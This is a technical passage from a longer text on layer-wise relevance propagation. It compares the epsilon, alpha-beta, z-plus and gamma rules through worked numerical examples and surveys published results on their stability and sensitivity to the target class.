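With a sigmoid and C_j = 1, the example neuron's messages would be about 52.5 and −52.0, even though the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues compared convolutional networks for handwritten digits with different activation functions. With sigmoid and softplus, LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions and concentrated the relevance on a few features. They suggest the growth of g(z)/z only as a likely explanation, but it fits the pattern well. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats the warning for such functions. GELU, which is common in language models, has g(0) = 0, and its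 g(z)/z always lies between 0 and 1.

Neurons with negative outputs are harmless under the basic rule as long as their relevance follows their activation. In the earlier example, the tanh neuron's message to the first input flipped from 100 to −100 because its relevance was fixed at 1. If the relevance is instead the activation times a derivative of 1, it changes sign with the pre-activation, and the first input receives about 9.97 on both sides of zero.

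The danger comes from rules that add a positive amount to the denominator. The gamma rule, for example, counts positive contributions 1 + γ times. With p and n again as the total sizes of the positive and negative contributions, its denominator is

(1 + γ) p − n

For an active ReLU neuron, p is larger than n, so the extra term moves the denominator further from zero. For a neuron with a negative pre-activation, it can move the denominator toward zero. For example, contributions of +10 and −12.4 sum to −2.4, which is not severe cancellation. With γ = 0.25, the denominator becomes 12.5 − 12.4 = 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 125 and −124. A ReLU would have set this neuron's output to zero, so the neuron would normally have no relevance to pass on. A participant in the GitHub discussion suggested that this mechanism might explain the ResNet50 heatmaps, in which a few spots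 held nearly all the visible relevance.

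## The epsilon rule

The simplest remedy for a small denominator is to add a constant to it. Bach and colleagues proposed this in the original LRP paper, right after their warning that relevances can become unbounded. Later papers call it the epsilon rule, or LRP-ε:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The user chooses a positive number ε. The sign function gives the added term the same sign as the pre-activation z_j, so the denominator's absolute value becomes |z_j| + ε, which is never smaller than ε.

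### Why ε needs a sign

The usual sign function returns 0 at 0, so a zero denominator would stay zero. The rule therefore sets sign(0) to 1. With contributions of +10 and −10, relevance 1 and ε = 0.01, the messages are 1,000 and −1,000, which are large but finite.

Leaving out the sign is a worse mistake. Suppose a tanh neuron has contributions of +10 and −10.1, so its pre-activation is −0.1. Adding an unsigned ε of 0.1 makes the denominator exactly zero, so the stabiliser itself causes a division by zero. An unsigned ε of 0.09 gives a denominator of −0.01 and messages of −1,000 and 1,010, ten times as large as with no stabiliser. With the sign, ε = 0.1 gives a denominator of −0.2 and messages of −50 and 50.5.

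Leaving out the sign of ε often goes unnoticed in ReLU networks, because neurons with negative pre-activations normally have no relevance. It can still matter at the output, where values can be negative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* prints the rule with an unsigned ε and sets it to 0.1 in every layer. Its network can produce negative forecasts, and a forecast of −0.1 would make the denominator zero if the code followed the printed formula.

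The GitHub discussion about ResNet50 contains a similar case. The code that reproduced the faulty heatmaps used a tutorial's version of the rule for the middle layers. It added a quarter of the layer's typical pre-activation without matching the sign of each pre-activation, and the user had set the additional safeguard against zero to 0. The user later compared several stabilisers on a few test values, including −ε, and concluded that the instability depended on how the program implemented the stabiliser.

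### Bound and absorption

Because the denominator is at least ε in absolute value, every message has an upper limit:

|R(i←j)| = |z_ij| / (|z_j| + ε) · |R_j| ≤ (|z_ij| / ε) · |R_j|

The limit still depends on the contribution as well as ε. A contribution of 10 can receive up to 1,000 times the neuron's relevance if ε is 0.01, and up to 10 times if ε is 1.

The price is conservation. Without a bias, the messages add up to

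Σ_i R(i←j) = |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

so the stabiliser absorbs the share ε / (|z_j| + ε). It takes half of the relevance when ε equals |z_j|, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs everything. The table applies the rule to the example neuron, with contributions of +10 and −9.9 and relevance 1.

| ε | Denominator | Messages | Total kept | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
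| 0 | 0.1 | 100 and −99 | 1 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 90.9 and −90 | 0.91 | 181 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 and −49.5 | 0.50 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9.09 and −9 | 0.09 | 18.1 |

Even with ε = 1, which absorbs 91% of the relevance, the messages are about nine times as large as the relevance the neuron received. Reducing the amplification factor to 1 would require ε = 19.8, and the neuron would then pass on only 0.5% of its relevance.

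The epsilon rule makes the messages less sensitive to small changes. When the second contribution goes from −9.9 to −9.99, the first message rises tenfold under the basic rule. It rises only from 50 to 90.9 with ε = 0.1, and from 9.09 to 9.90 with ε = 1.

The two messages have the same ratio, 10 to −9.9, in every row of the table because the stabiliser shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same factor. If the example neuron were the only one in its layer, a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would look the same for every ε.

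Adding ε changes the balance between neurons. In the earlier example with contributions of +10, −9.95 and +0.05, the basic rule assigned 0.5 to the +0.05 contribution but only 0.3 to an input that supplied 30% of another neuron's sum, where nothing cancelled. With ε = 0.1, the +0.05 contribution receives 0.25. If the other neuron's sum is 10, its input still receives 0.297 and now ranks higher, which is the sensible order.

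Absorption compounds over layers. If all the relevance passes through neurons with a pre-activation of 1, an ε of 0.1 absorbs 9% of the relevance reaching each layer, and 39% of the original relevance is left after ten layers.

### A softer switch in ReLU networks

Since the basic rule reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks, it might seem that ε has nothing to do there, but it also affects what happens when a neuron switches off. As before, let C_j be the relevance of neuron j divided by its activation. The epsilon rule gives

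R_i = x_i · Σ_(j active) w_ij · z_j / (z_j + ε) · C_j

The epsilon rule differs from gradient × input only by the factor z_j / (z_j + ε). As z_j increases from zero, this factor rises gradually, reaching 0.5 at z_j = ε and 0.91 at z_j = 10ε, whereas the derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the pre-activation passes zero.

Suppose the example neuron again feeds an output neuron with weight 1 and receives relevance 0.1. For simplicity, we ignore absorption at the output. Under the basic rule, the neuron's messages stay near 10 in absolute value until it switches off. With ε = 0.1, the messages start at 5 and −4.95. They shrink to 0.91 and −0.91 by the time the second contribution reaches −9.99, so the remaining drop to zero is small when the neuron switches off.

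In a network with only ReLU layers, any ε above zero makes the heatmap a continuous function of the image. This partly counteracts the shattered gradients of deep networks, but only if ε is large enough. With ε = 10^-6, the factor rises so steeply that it is practically still a jump. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses a fairly large ε of 0.1, which damps relevance passing through neurons with small pre-activations, and describes the effect as smoothing.

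### Why no value suits every network

ε is added to a pre-activation, so it has the same units, and whether 0.1 is large or small depends on the scale of the layer. In a ReLU network this scale is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all weights into a neuron by 1,000 and dividing all weights out of it by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The example neuron would then have contributions of 10,000 and −9,900 and a pre-activation of 100, and an ε of 0.1 would absorb only 0.1% of its relevance. Scaling in the opposite direction gives a pre-activation of 0.0001, and the same ε would absorb 99.9%. Three networks that compute the same function would have different heatmaps.

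The rule also does not distinguish cancellation from a sum that is small for other reasons. A neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 has the same pre-activation as the example neuron, 0.1, and loses the same half of its relevance at ε = 0.1, although the basic rule would have handled it well. A neuron with contributions of 1,000 and −990 has severe cancellation, with an amplification factor of 199, but loses only 1% of its relevance at the same ε.

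In the GitHub discussion, a developer of Zennit concluded that the library could not adopt one solution for all cases. He proposed letting users choose between three stabilisers:

- A fixed stabiliser adds ε to the absolute value of every pre-activation, as in the original rule.
- A scaled stabiliser multiplies ε by the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations, which is the square root of their average square, before adding it.
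- Clipping raises the absolute value of the denominator to ε if it is smaller, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The next table compares them for ε = 0.2 in a layer whose root mean square is 2. The last column is for a neuron with a more typical pre-activation of 2.

| Stabiliser | Denominator of the example neuron | Its messages | Total kept | Total kept at pre-activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
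| Fixed | 0.3 | 33.3 and −33 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Scaled | 0.5 | 20 and −19.8 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Clipped | 0.2 | 50 and −49.5 | 0.50 | 1 |

Scaling removes the dependence on the layer's overall scale, so a setting can carry over from one layer or network to another. It does not help if only one neuron has an unusual scale. It also makes the stabiliser depend on the image, because the proposed code averages over all neurons of the layer for each input. A few very strong activations would therefore increase the absorption in the layer's other neurons. Clipping has the advantage that neurons with pre-activations above ε conserve their relevance exactly. It places the same limit on the messages as the fixed stabiliser.

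### Library defaults and half precision

The proposed Zennit code uses a fixed stabiliser of 10^-6 by default. tdhook, a newer library that adapts its LRP code from Zennit and from a library for transformers, uses 10^-6 for the epsilon rule and for the safeguards in its other rules. With this value, the messages for the example neuron are 99.999 and −98.999. The default prevents division by zero but does almost nothing to limit the inflated relevances that cancellation causes, so anyone who wants protection from them has to choose a larger value.

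In half precision, an epsilon of 10^-6 may not prevent the division problem. Numbers near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart in this format, so adding 10^-6 to a pre-activation of 0.1 has no effect. Adding it changes only pre-activations below about 0.004. If the contributions cancel exactly, the denominator is 10^-6, and dividing a relevance of 1 by it gives a million, which exceeds the half-precision maximum of 65,504 and becomes infinity.

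tdhook's documentation of its rules gives no separate default for half precision. The format's limits suggest doing the division in single precision or raising ε. With a relevance of 1, ε would have to be at least 0.000015 to avoid infinity in this step, and more if multiplying by a large contribution could also exceed the limit.

### Values in use

Published values of ε differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because researchers use it for different purposes. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) used the smallest, 10^-16, in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, where their networks predict how an infection spreads between people and how well molecules dissolve in water. The only purpose they state for ε is avoiding division by zero. They had first tried the alpha-beta rule but found it quite unstable when inputs or weights were zero, as many were in their data and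 networks.

Baldassarre and Azizpour's published formula counts only positive contributions, which cannot cancel. However, their heatmap for sucrose has both positive and negative relevance, which this formula could not produce from a single output. Their code therefore probably used all contributions, in which case an ε of 10^-16 would not have protected against cancellation.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) chose ε by trial for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and use gates to control what they remember. For small networks that added or subtracted two numbers, they needed no stabiliser and set ε to 0. For a network that rated the sentiment of film reviews, they used 0.001 with most variants of LRP. For a variant called LRP-prop, they tried seven values from 0.001 to 1 and used 0.2, the lowest that was numerically stable.

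LRP-prop needed a larger ε because it has an additional denominator whose terms can cancel. In an LSTM, a gate with a value between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal that is usually between −1 and 1. LRP-prop splits the product's relevance between the gate and the signal in proportion to their values, so the denominator is their sum. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.49, the sum is 0.01 and the gate receives 50 times the product's relevance. Adding an ε of 0.2 to the denominator reduces this to 2.4 times.

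LRP-prop was stable but explained predictions poorly. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words per sentence, most relevant first, and measured how much accuracy fell, on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and a method that tests each word by removing it scores 100. LRP-prop scored 15, while a variant that gives all relevance to the signal and none to the gate scored 97. Small denominators were probably not the main reason for LRP-prop's low score, because a variant that divides by the sum of absolute values, where nothing can cancel, scored −1.

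*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses an ε of 0.1, which is large compared with the library defaults. The network worked with data standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so 0.1 was probably a noticeable fraction of many pre-activations but not larger than most of them.

### The Fisher-vector experiment

The largest value comes from *Analyzing Classifiers*, in which Bach and colleagues set ε to 100. They needed to pass relevance from the entries of a Fisher vector to the local descriptors of the image regions. They compared the basic rule, the epsilon rule and a rule that divides by absolute values, using random orderings of the descriptors as a baseline.

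Small denominators are harmful in this classifier because an entry's relevance shrinks more slowly than the sum that produces the entry. Before classifying, the program replaces each entry with the square root of its absolute value and restores the sign. The relevance is roughly proportional to this root, so if cancellation makes the sum 100 times smaller, the relevance falls only tenfold and the quotient R_j / z_j grows tenfold. Bach and colleagues also spread the classifier's bias equally over the entries, which adds a part to each relevance that does not shrink with the sum.

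Bach and colleagues tested the heatmaps with a version of pixel flipping that replaces descriptors instead of pixels. To keep the altered data realistic, they drew the replacements from the statistical model of typical descriptors on which the Fisher vector is based. Changing pixels would have required a lot of recalculation, because each pixel belongs to many overlapping descriptors. It could also have misled the classifier, since a blurred patch may look like sky or water and random colours create artificial edges.

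The images came from the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects. For each correct detection, the program replaced the 10,000 most relevant descriptors in 100 batches and recorded the classifier's score after each batch. An image had 69,000 descriptors on average, so this was about a seventh of them. The program did this five times for each of the 5,774 correct detections, producing 28,870 curves. The main measure was again the average drop in score. A second measure was the proportion of curves in which the score changed sign, which meant the classifier no longer detected the object.

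The epsilon rule gave the best heatmaps even though, as Bach and colleagues point out, it breaks conservation. They used it with ε = 100 for the rest of their analysis of Fisher vectors.

This is less surprising because the test, like other forms of pixel flipping, does not account for how much relevance the stabiliser absorbs overall. When ε is much larger than the sums, all denominators are nearly the same size, and the rule hardly normalises the contributions. Take two sums with relevance 1, one with contributions of +10 and −9.9 and the other with two contributions of 5. Under the basic rule, the +10 receives 200 times as much relevance as each 5. With ε = 100, it receives 0.100 and each 5 receives 0.045, only about twice as much. How close the experiment came to this limit depends on the size of the sums, which ran over tens of thousands of descriptors.

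The experiment is good evidence that a strong stabiliser can improve the ranking when cancellation distorts it, but it does not justify using ε = 100 in neural networks, where pre-activations have a different scale and the relevance often shrinks together with the denominator.

### Is the result still a decomposition?

The main objection to the epsilon rule is that the relevances are no longer shares of the output. If the output is 10 and the heatmap adds up to 4, we could say that a region with relevance 2 accounts for 20% of the output or for half of the explained part, but neither description is quite right. The fraction of the output that is lost also differs between images, so equal relevances in two heatmaps need not mean the same thing.

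Bach and colleagues mention in *Analyzing Classifiers* that ε can generate relevance as well as absorb it, so the total can grow. At a single neuron without a bias, ε only absorbs relevance, but absorbing negative relevance raises the total. For example, if two neurons have relevance 3 and −2, and ε absorbs half of the −2 and almost none of the 3, the total rises from 1 to nearly 2.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) makes conservation a central condition. It first defines relevance for walks, which are paths through the network with one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a set of separate walks is the sum of their relevances, and all walks together have relevance 1. A neuron's relevance is the total for all walks that pass through it. This definition resembles probability, except that values can be negative, and it makes relevances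 comparable between layers.

The framework covers propagation methods that conserve relevance, so it excludes the epsilon rule whenever ε absorbs relevance. With ε = 0.1, the example neuron receives relevance 1, but the walks that continue from it to the inputs carry only 0.5, so its relevance no longer has a single value. Dividing the final heatmap by its total would make it sum to 1 again but would not fix this mismatch inside the network. An artificial input added to each neuron could collect the absorbed relevance, much as some papers treat the bias. This would formally restore conservation, but it would assign part of the explanation to something that is not in the image.

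One could argue that the lost relevance was not worth keeping. When a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, they provide strong evidence in both directions and the neuron passes on almost nothing, so its relevance is weak or contradictory evidence. Bach and colleagues' experiment supports this view, as does their remark that dividing by a number close to zero emphasises otherwise insignificant descriptors.

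The reply is only partly convincing, because much of the lost relevance can come from other neurons. In a ReLU network, the amount that ε absorbs at an active neuron is

C_j · ε · z_j / (z_j + ε)

For a given C_j, the lost relevance grows with the pre-activation. With C_j = 1 and ε = 0.1, the example neuron has relevance 0.1 and loses 0.05. A neuron with a pre-activation of 10 and no cancellation has relevance 10 and loses 0.099, about twice as much. That is only 1% of its relevance, but a network may have many such neurons. Clipping fits the argument better because it takes nothing from neurons with pre-activations above ε, although it still weakens neurons whose contributions are small without cancelling.

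## Treating positive and negative contributions separately

The epsilon rule adds a constant to a sum in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed in the same paper, never forms that sum. It divides a neuron's relevance once among the positive contributions and once among the negative ones, then combines the results with fixed weights α and β:

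R(i←j) = (α · z_ij^+ / Σ_k z_kj^+ − β · z_ij^- / Σ_k z_kj^-) · R_j

Here z_ij^+ equals the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_ij^- equals the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. The weights satisfy α − β = 1, with β ≥ 0. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1 with a negative β, so their β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 in most later papers. Baldassarre and Azizpour kept the original convention, while Binder and colleagues replaced α with 1 + β.

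All terms in each denominator have the same sign, so they can't cancel. Inputs with positive contributions together receive α times the neuron's relevance, and those with negative contributions receive −β times it. This conserves total relevance as long as both kinds are present. The amplification factor is then α + β, or 1 + 2β, regardless of the cancellation ratio. The table applies the rule to the example neuron, with contributions of +10 and −9.9 and relevance 1.

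| Rule | Messages | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 100 and −99 | 199 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 and −1 | 3 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 5 and −4 | 9 |

If the second contribution changes to −9.99, the basic rule's messages grow tenfold, while those of the alpha-beta rule stay exactly the same.

### Negligible and missing contributions

The basic rule acts like an alpha-beta rule whose α and β differ from neuron to neuron. For an active neuron without a bias, the positive inputs together receive α = 1/(1 − c) times the neuron's relevance, and the negative inputs together receive −β times, where β = c/(1 − c) and c is the cancellation ratio. This gives β = 99 for the example neuron and β = 1 for a neuron with c = 0.5. Setting β = 1 everywhere therefore reduces the amount of negative relevance at neurons where c is above 0.5, but increases it where c is below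 0.5.

This increase can be extreme. With contributions of +10 and −0.001, hardly anything cancels, and the basic rule gives messages of about 1.0001 and −0.0001. With β = 1, the messages are 2 and −1. The second input receives the entire negative share because it is the only negative one, however small its contribution. Its message is about 10,000 times as large as under the basic rule.

If that contribution becomes exactly zero, the negative quotient is 0/0. A program that replaces 0/0 with zero sends 2 to the first input and nothing to the second, which doubles the relevance. Adding a small stabiliser to the denominator has the same effect. Switching to α = 1, β = 0 at such neurons restores conservation, but the relevance sent to the first input then drops abruptly from 2 to 1 when a contribution changes from −0.001 to zero.

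This is probably why Baldassarre and Azizpour found the rule unstable with zero inputs or weights. They report the problem only for β ≠ 0 and give no measurements. Many of their zeros came from one-hot encoding, which represents a category, such as an atom's type, as a list of zeros with a single one. Many also came from L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights to zero. In their infection data, they coded yes-or-no features as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. This helps relevance reach the inputs, because an input of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance.

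Setting β = 0 removes the negative quotient from the formula. An active ReLU neuron has a positive contribution unless a positive bias alone keeps it active. In that case the positive quotient is also 0/0, unless the denominator includes the bias, as in Baldassarre and Azizpour's version.

### The z-plus rule and deep Taylor decomposition

The case α = 1, β = 0 is also known as the z-plus rule:

R(i←j) = (z_ij^+ / Σ_k z_kj^+) · R_j

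Montavon and colleagues derived it in 2017 from deep Taylor decomposition, and Sixt and Landgraf retrace the steps. Suppose that a ReLU neuron's relevance equals its activation. As long as the neuron is active, this is a linear function of the inputs with slopes w_ij. The theory picks a root point x̃, where the function is zero, and gives each input the part of the change that it accounts for:

R(i←j) = w_ij · (x_i − x̃_i)

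One way to find a root point is to start at the actual input and move in some direction v until the function reaches zero. Substituting that point into the formula gives

R(i←j) = (w_ij v_i / Σ_k w_kj v_k) · R_j

Each direction produces a different propagation rule. Moving toward the origin (v = x) gives the basic rule, with the bias left out of the denominator. Changing only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, gives the z-plus rule. Moving along the weights (v = w) gives a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

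To compare them, let both inputs of the example neuron be 1, with weights 10 and −9.9. Its activation and relevance are then both 0.1.

| Direction of movement | Root point | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the origin (basic rule) | (0, 0) | 10 and −9.9 |
| Positive weights only (z-plus rule) | (0.99, 1) | 0.1 and 0 |
| Along the weights (squared weights) | (0.995, 1.005) | 0.0505 and 0.0495 |

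All three pairs of messages add up to 0.1. The basic rule's messages are large because its root point is far from the input. Lowering the first input by 1% would be enough to switch the neuron off, and the z-plus rule uses this nearby point as its root point. Its root points also stay non-negative, which suits layers whose inputs come from ReLU neurons.

For deep networks, the theory relies on the assumption that relevance is proportional to activation. The constant of proportionality drops out of the formula, so the same rules apply at every layer. Sixt and Landgraf object that this constant can't be the same for all inputs. It could be locally constant if the root point stayed within the region where the network is linear, but the method doesn't ensure this.

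They tested the assumption on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, using 1,000 random inputs. None of the four rules they tried kept all its root points in the right region. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, which lies between the basic rule and the z-plus rule, only 38.7% of the root points met the necessary condition of having the same gradient as the input. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the assumption fails in practice.

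Their broader objection is that a suitable choice of root points can justify any heatmap if the points may vary with the input, because their derivatives then enter the relevance of the layers below. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore can't establish that the z-plus rule is the correct one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calls the rule for each layer a design choice that should be justified. The z-plus rule is numerically stable regardless of how it is derived, because it divides by a sum of positive terms.

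### Bounds over many layers

Binder and colleagues prove limits for the alpha-beta rule over many layers. The relevance starts with a total of 1, divided among the outputs in non-negative shares. After t backward steps, the positive relevances add up to at most

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and the negative ones to no less than −2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1). If β = 0, every relevance lies between 0 and 1. The limits contain no weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient is a product of the norms of all the weight matrices, which can be very large.

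For β = 1, the limit on the positive relevance is 2 after one layer, 512 after five and 524,288 after ten. The amplification factors give a tighter limit. Each step multiplies the total absolute relevance by at most 1 + 2β, and conservation keeps the signed sum at 1, so the positive part is at most ((1 + 2β)^t + 1)/2 after t layers. For β = 1 and ten layers, this is 29,525. The alpha-beta rule with β = 1 therefore prevents the extreme inflation at a single neuron, but it could still inflate relevance considerably in a deep network.

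Binder and colleagues also measured how quickly averages of heatmaps converge. For each of the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, they altered the colours at random, averaged the heatmaps of 25 to 100 altered copies, and compared this average with one from a separate set of copies. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, the median difference between the averages was 1,247 to 1,796 times as large for the squared gradient as for the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, and 193 to 279 times as large as with β = 1.

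Most of this gap comes from the overall scale of the heatmaps. When Binder and colleagues scaled each average to the same length, the ratios fell to between 2.1 and 3.0 for β = 0 and between 0.9 and 1.3 for β = 1. The heatmap's pattern was therefore more stable with β = 0, but hardly more stable with β = 1, than the gradient's pattern.

### Losing the sign of the evidence

The z-plus rule gives no relevance to an input with a negative contribution, whether that contribution is −0.001 or −9.9. If the output is positive, the heatmap therefore contains no negative relevance. Bach and colleagues had criticised division by absolute values for the same loss of negative relevance. In their example of a handwritten 4, the gap at the top could no longer count as evidence against a "9".

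It is hard to tell from a photograph how much this matters, because the correct attribution is unknown. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore built a task with a known answer. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each, using the correlations found in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of 458 functions, one for each grid point:

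F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + … + C_458(x_458)

Each function C_i is piecewise linear and is zero at an input of zero. The true attribution for grid point i, compared with a map of zeros, is C_i(x_i), which can be positive or negative. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 900,000 maps and kept the rest for testing. In one example, the basic rule's heatmap had a correlation of about 0.82 with the true attribution, while the z-plus rule did not preserve the signs of the contributions.

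The same group used a convolutional network in a later benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). They generated 65 by 65 pixel images containing outlines of circles and squares. The network had to decide which shape covered more pixels, and was right on slightly more than 99% of the test images. Pixels in circles count for the answer "circles" and pixels in squares count against it, so a correct heatmap needs both signs.

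The z-plus rule again could not separate positive from negative contributions. A composite of rules did much better. It applied the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers below, and its heatmaps had correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the true attribution. The correlation fell to about 0.7 when the composite also used a flat rule in the lowest layers. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, so it gives relevance even to blank pixels.

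The composite works here because the basic rule can send positive relevance to one part of the image and negative relevance to another before the z-plus rule passes each down to nearby pixels. The benchmark suits this approach because its circles and squares don't overlap. If evidence for and against an answer came from the same few pixels, the convolutional layers could not separate it.

### Convergence to a single heatmap

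Discarding negative contributions also makes heatmaps for different outputs more alike. Suppose neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to the first of two neurons below and 30% to the second, while neuron B passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. For one class, all the relevance starts at A, and for another, it all starts at B. The table shows the first neuron's share of the relevance in each lower layer if every layer uses the same percentages.

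| Backward steps | Class that starts at A | Class that starts at B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.002 |

After ten steps the difference is about 0.000006, and the two classes have practically the same heatmap.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove a general version of this in *When Explanations Lie*. Under the z-plus rule, each layer's matrix has no negative entries, and the product of a long sequence of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. Any starting relevance then gives the same heatmap except for its scale, and scaling the heatmap for display removes that difference. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In simulations, the product converged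 exponentially fast. Convergence should be slower with convolutional layers than with fully connected ones, because each convolutional neuron mixes information only from a small area.

This loss of target sensitivity has the same cause as the rule's stability. For a given image, LRP is linear in the starting relevance, so the difference between two heatmaps passes through the layers just as relevance does. With an amplification factor of 1, the total absolute difference cannot grow, and it shrinks wherever its positive and negative parts reach the same neuron and cancel. Negative entries can prevent this shrinkage. If A sent 2 and −1 to the neurons below and B sent −1 and 2, the difference between the classes would triple at every step, but the total absolute relevance could triple too.

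Sixt and colleagues tested several attribution methods on 200 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They first compared the heatmap for the correct class with that for a random class, using a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z-plus heatmaps for the two animals looked the same. The heatmaps also stayed nearly the same when the researchers replaced the later layers' weights with random numbers, which destroys the network's ability to classify.

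Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence directly by starting from pairs of random relevance vectors instead of a class and computing their cosine similarity at each layer, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all methods except the basic rule and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. The alpha-beta rule converged even with α = 2 and β = 1, so having some negative entries isn't enough to prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but they note that sufficiently large values make the heatmaps rather noisy.

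Composites only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers, heatmaps from a composite changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights. However, the basic rule in the upper layers mainly strengthened or weakened whole areas of the heatmap, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which averages over the whole image before a single fully connected layer, the composite still converged.

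### Replies from the authors of LRP

Some of the researchers who developed LRP had also noticed the loss of target sensitivity. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2018 review by Montavon, Samek and Müller, which recommends using few fully connected layers so that relevance remains linked to the predicted concept. In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original LRP paper, reported that a composite restored sensitivity to the class.

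In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek questioned whether the convergence matters in ordinary networks. They used CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects, where the objects relevant to each question are known. The z-plus rule highlighted these objects particularly well, and they suggested that the convergence might become predominant only in networks with very many layers. The results of Sixt and colleagues don't fit this suggestion, because they found a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 in a network with only six layers.

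Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another shape, and with heatmaps for a different question. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

They attribute this to the network's architecture, which combines the question with every pair of image locations. A new question changes the activations, which the z-plus rule depends on. Explaining a different answer to the same question changes only the starting relevance, and the influence of that change is lost as relevance is propagated back through the network. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without explaining why the network answered "cube" instead of "sphere". This also limits what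 the benchmark can show, since it checks only whether the relevance is on the right object.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that attributions of this kind show which input information the network uses and are not scores for the inputs. This reading would make the similar heatmaps less puzzling, but it would mean giving up the claim that LRP divides one chosen output among the inputs.

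Binder and colleagues see the low sensitivity to random weights as a form of robustness and explain it with their bounds, which don't depend on the size of the weights. The bounds explain why the relevances stay within the same range when the weights change, but not why the pattern stays the same, since very different heatmaps can all have values between 0 and 1.

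## The gamma rule

The epsilon rule loses relevance, and the z-plus rule discards all negative evidence. The gamma rule, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the first problem and lets the user limit the second. It multiplies each positive contribution by 1 + γ, in both the numerator and the denominator:

R(i←j) = (z_ij + γ z_ij^+) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z_kj^+) · R_j

The user sets γ to zero or a positive number. With γ = 0, the formula is the same as the basic rule. As γ grows, the terms without γ become negligible and the formula approaches the z-plus rule. The table applies the formula to the example neuron, with contributions of +10 and −9.9 and relevance 1. With γ = 0.25, the contribution of +10 counts as 12.5, so the denominator is 12.5 − 9.9 = 2.6.

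| γ | Denominator | Messages | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 and −99 | 199 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 20.8 and −19.8 | 40.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 4.81 and −3.81 | 8.62 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 1.98 and −0.98 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1,000.1 | 1.01 and −0.01 | 1.02 |

The messages add up to 1 in every row. The gamma rule also makes them less sensitive to small changes in the contributions. When the second contribution goes from −9.9 to −9.99, the first message rises tenfold under the basic rule, but only from 4.81 to 4.98 with γ = 0.25.

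### Relation to the epsilon and alpha-beta rules

If p is the total of the positive contributions, the denominator for a neuron without a bias is z_j + γp. For an active neuron, this is the same denominator as in an epsilon rule with ε = γp, set separately for each neuron. The epsilon rule loses the relevance that ε absorbs, while the gamma rule keeps it. For the example neuron, γ = 0.25 corresponds to ε = 2.5. The epsilon rule would produce messages of 3.85 and −3.81 and lose 0.96 of the relevance. The gamma rule adds this 0.96 to the first message, which becomes 4.81.

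Since γp scales with the contributions, γ has no units and the scale of a layer does not affect the messages. Contributions of 10,000 and −9,900 give the same messages as 10 and −9.9. A neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 divides its relevance 60 to 40 at any γ, whereas an ε of 0.1 would absorb half of it.

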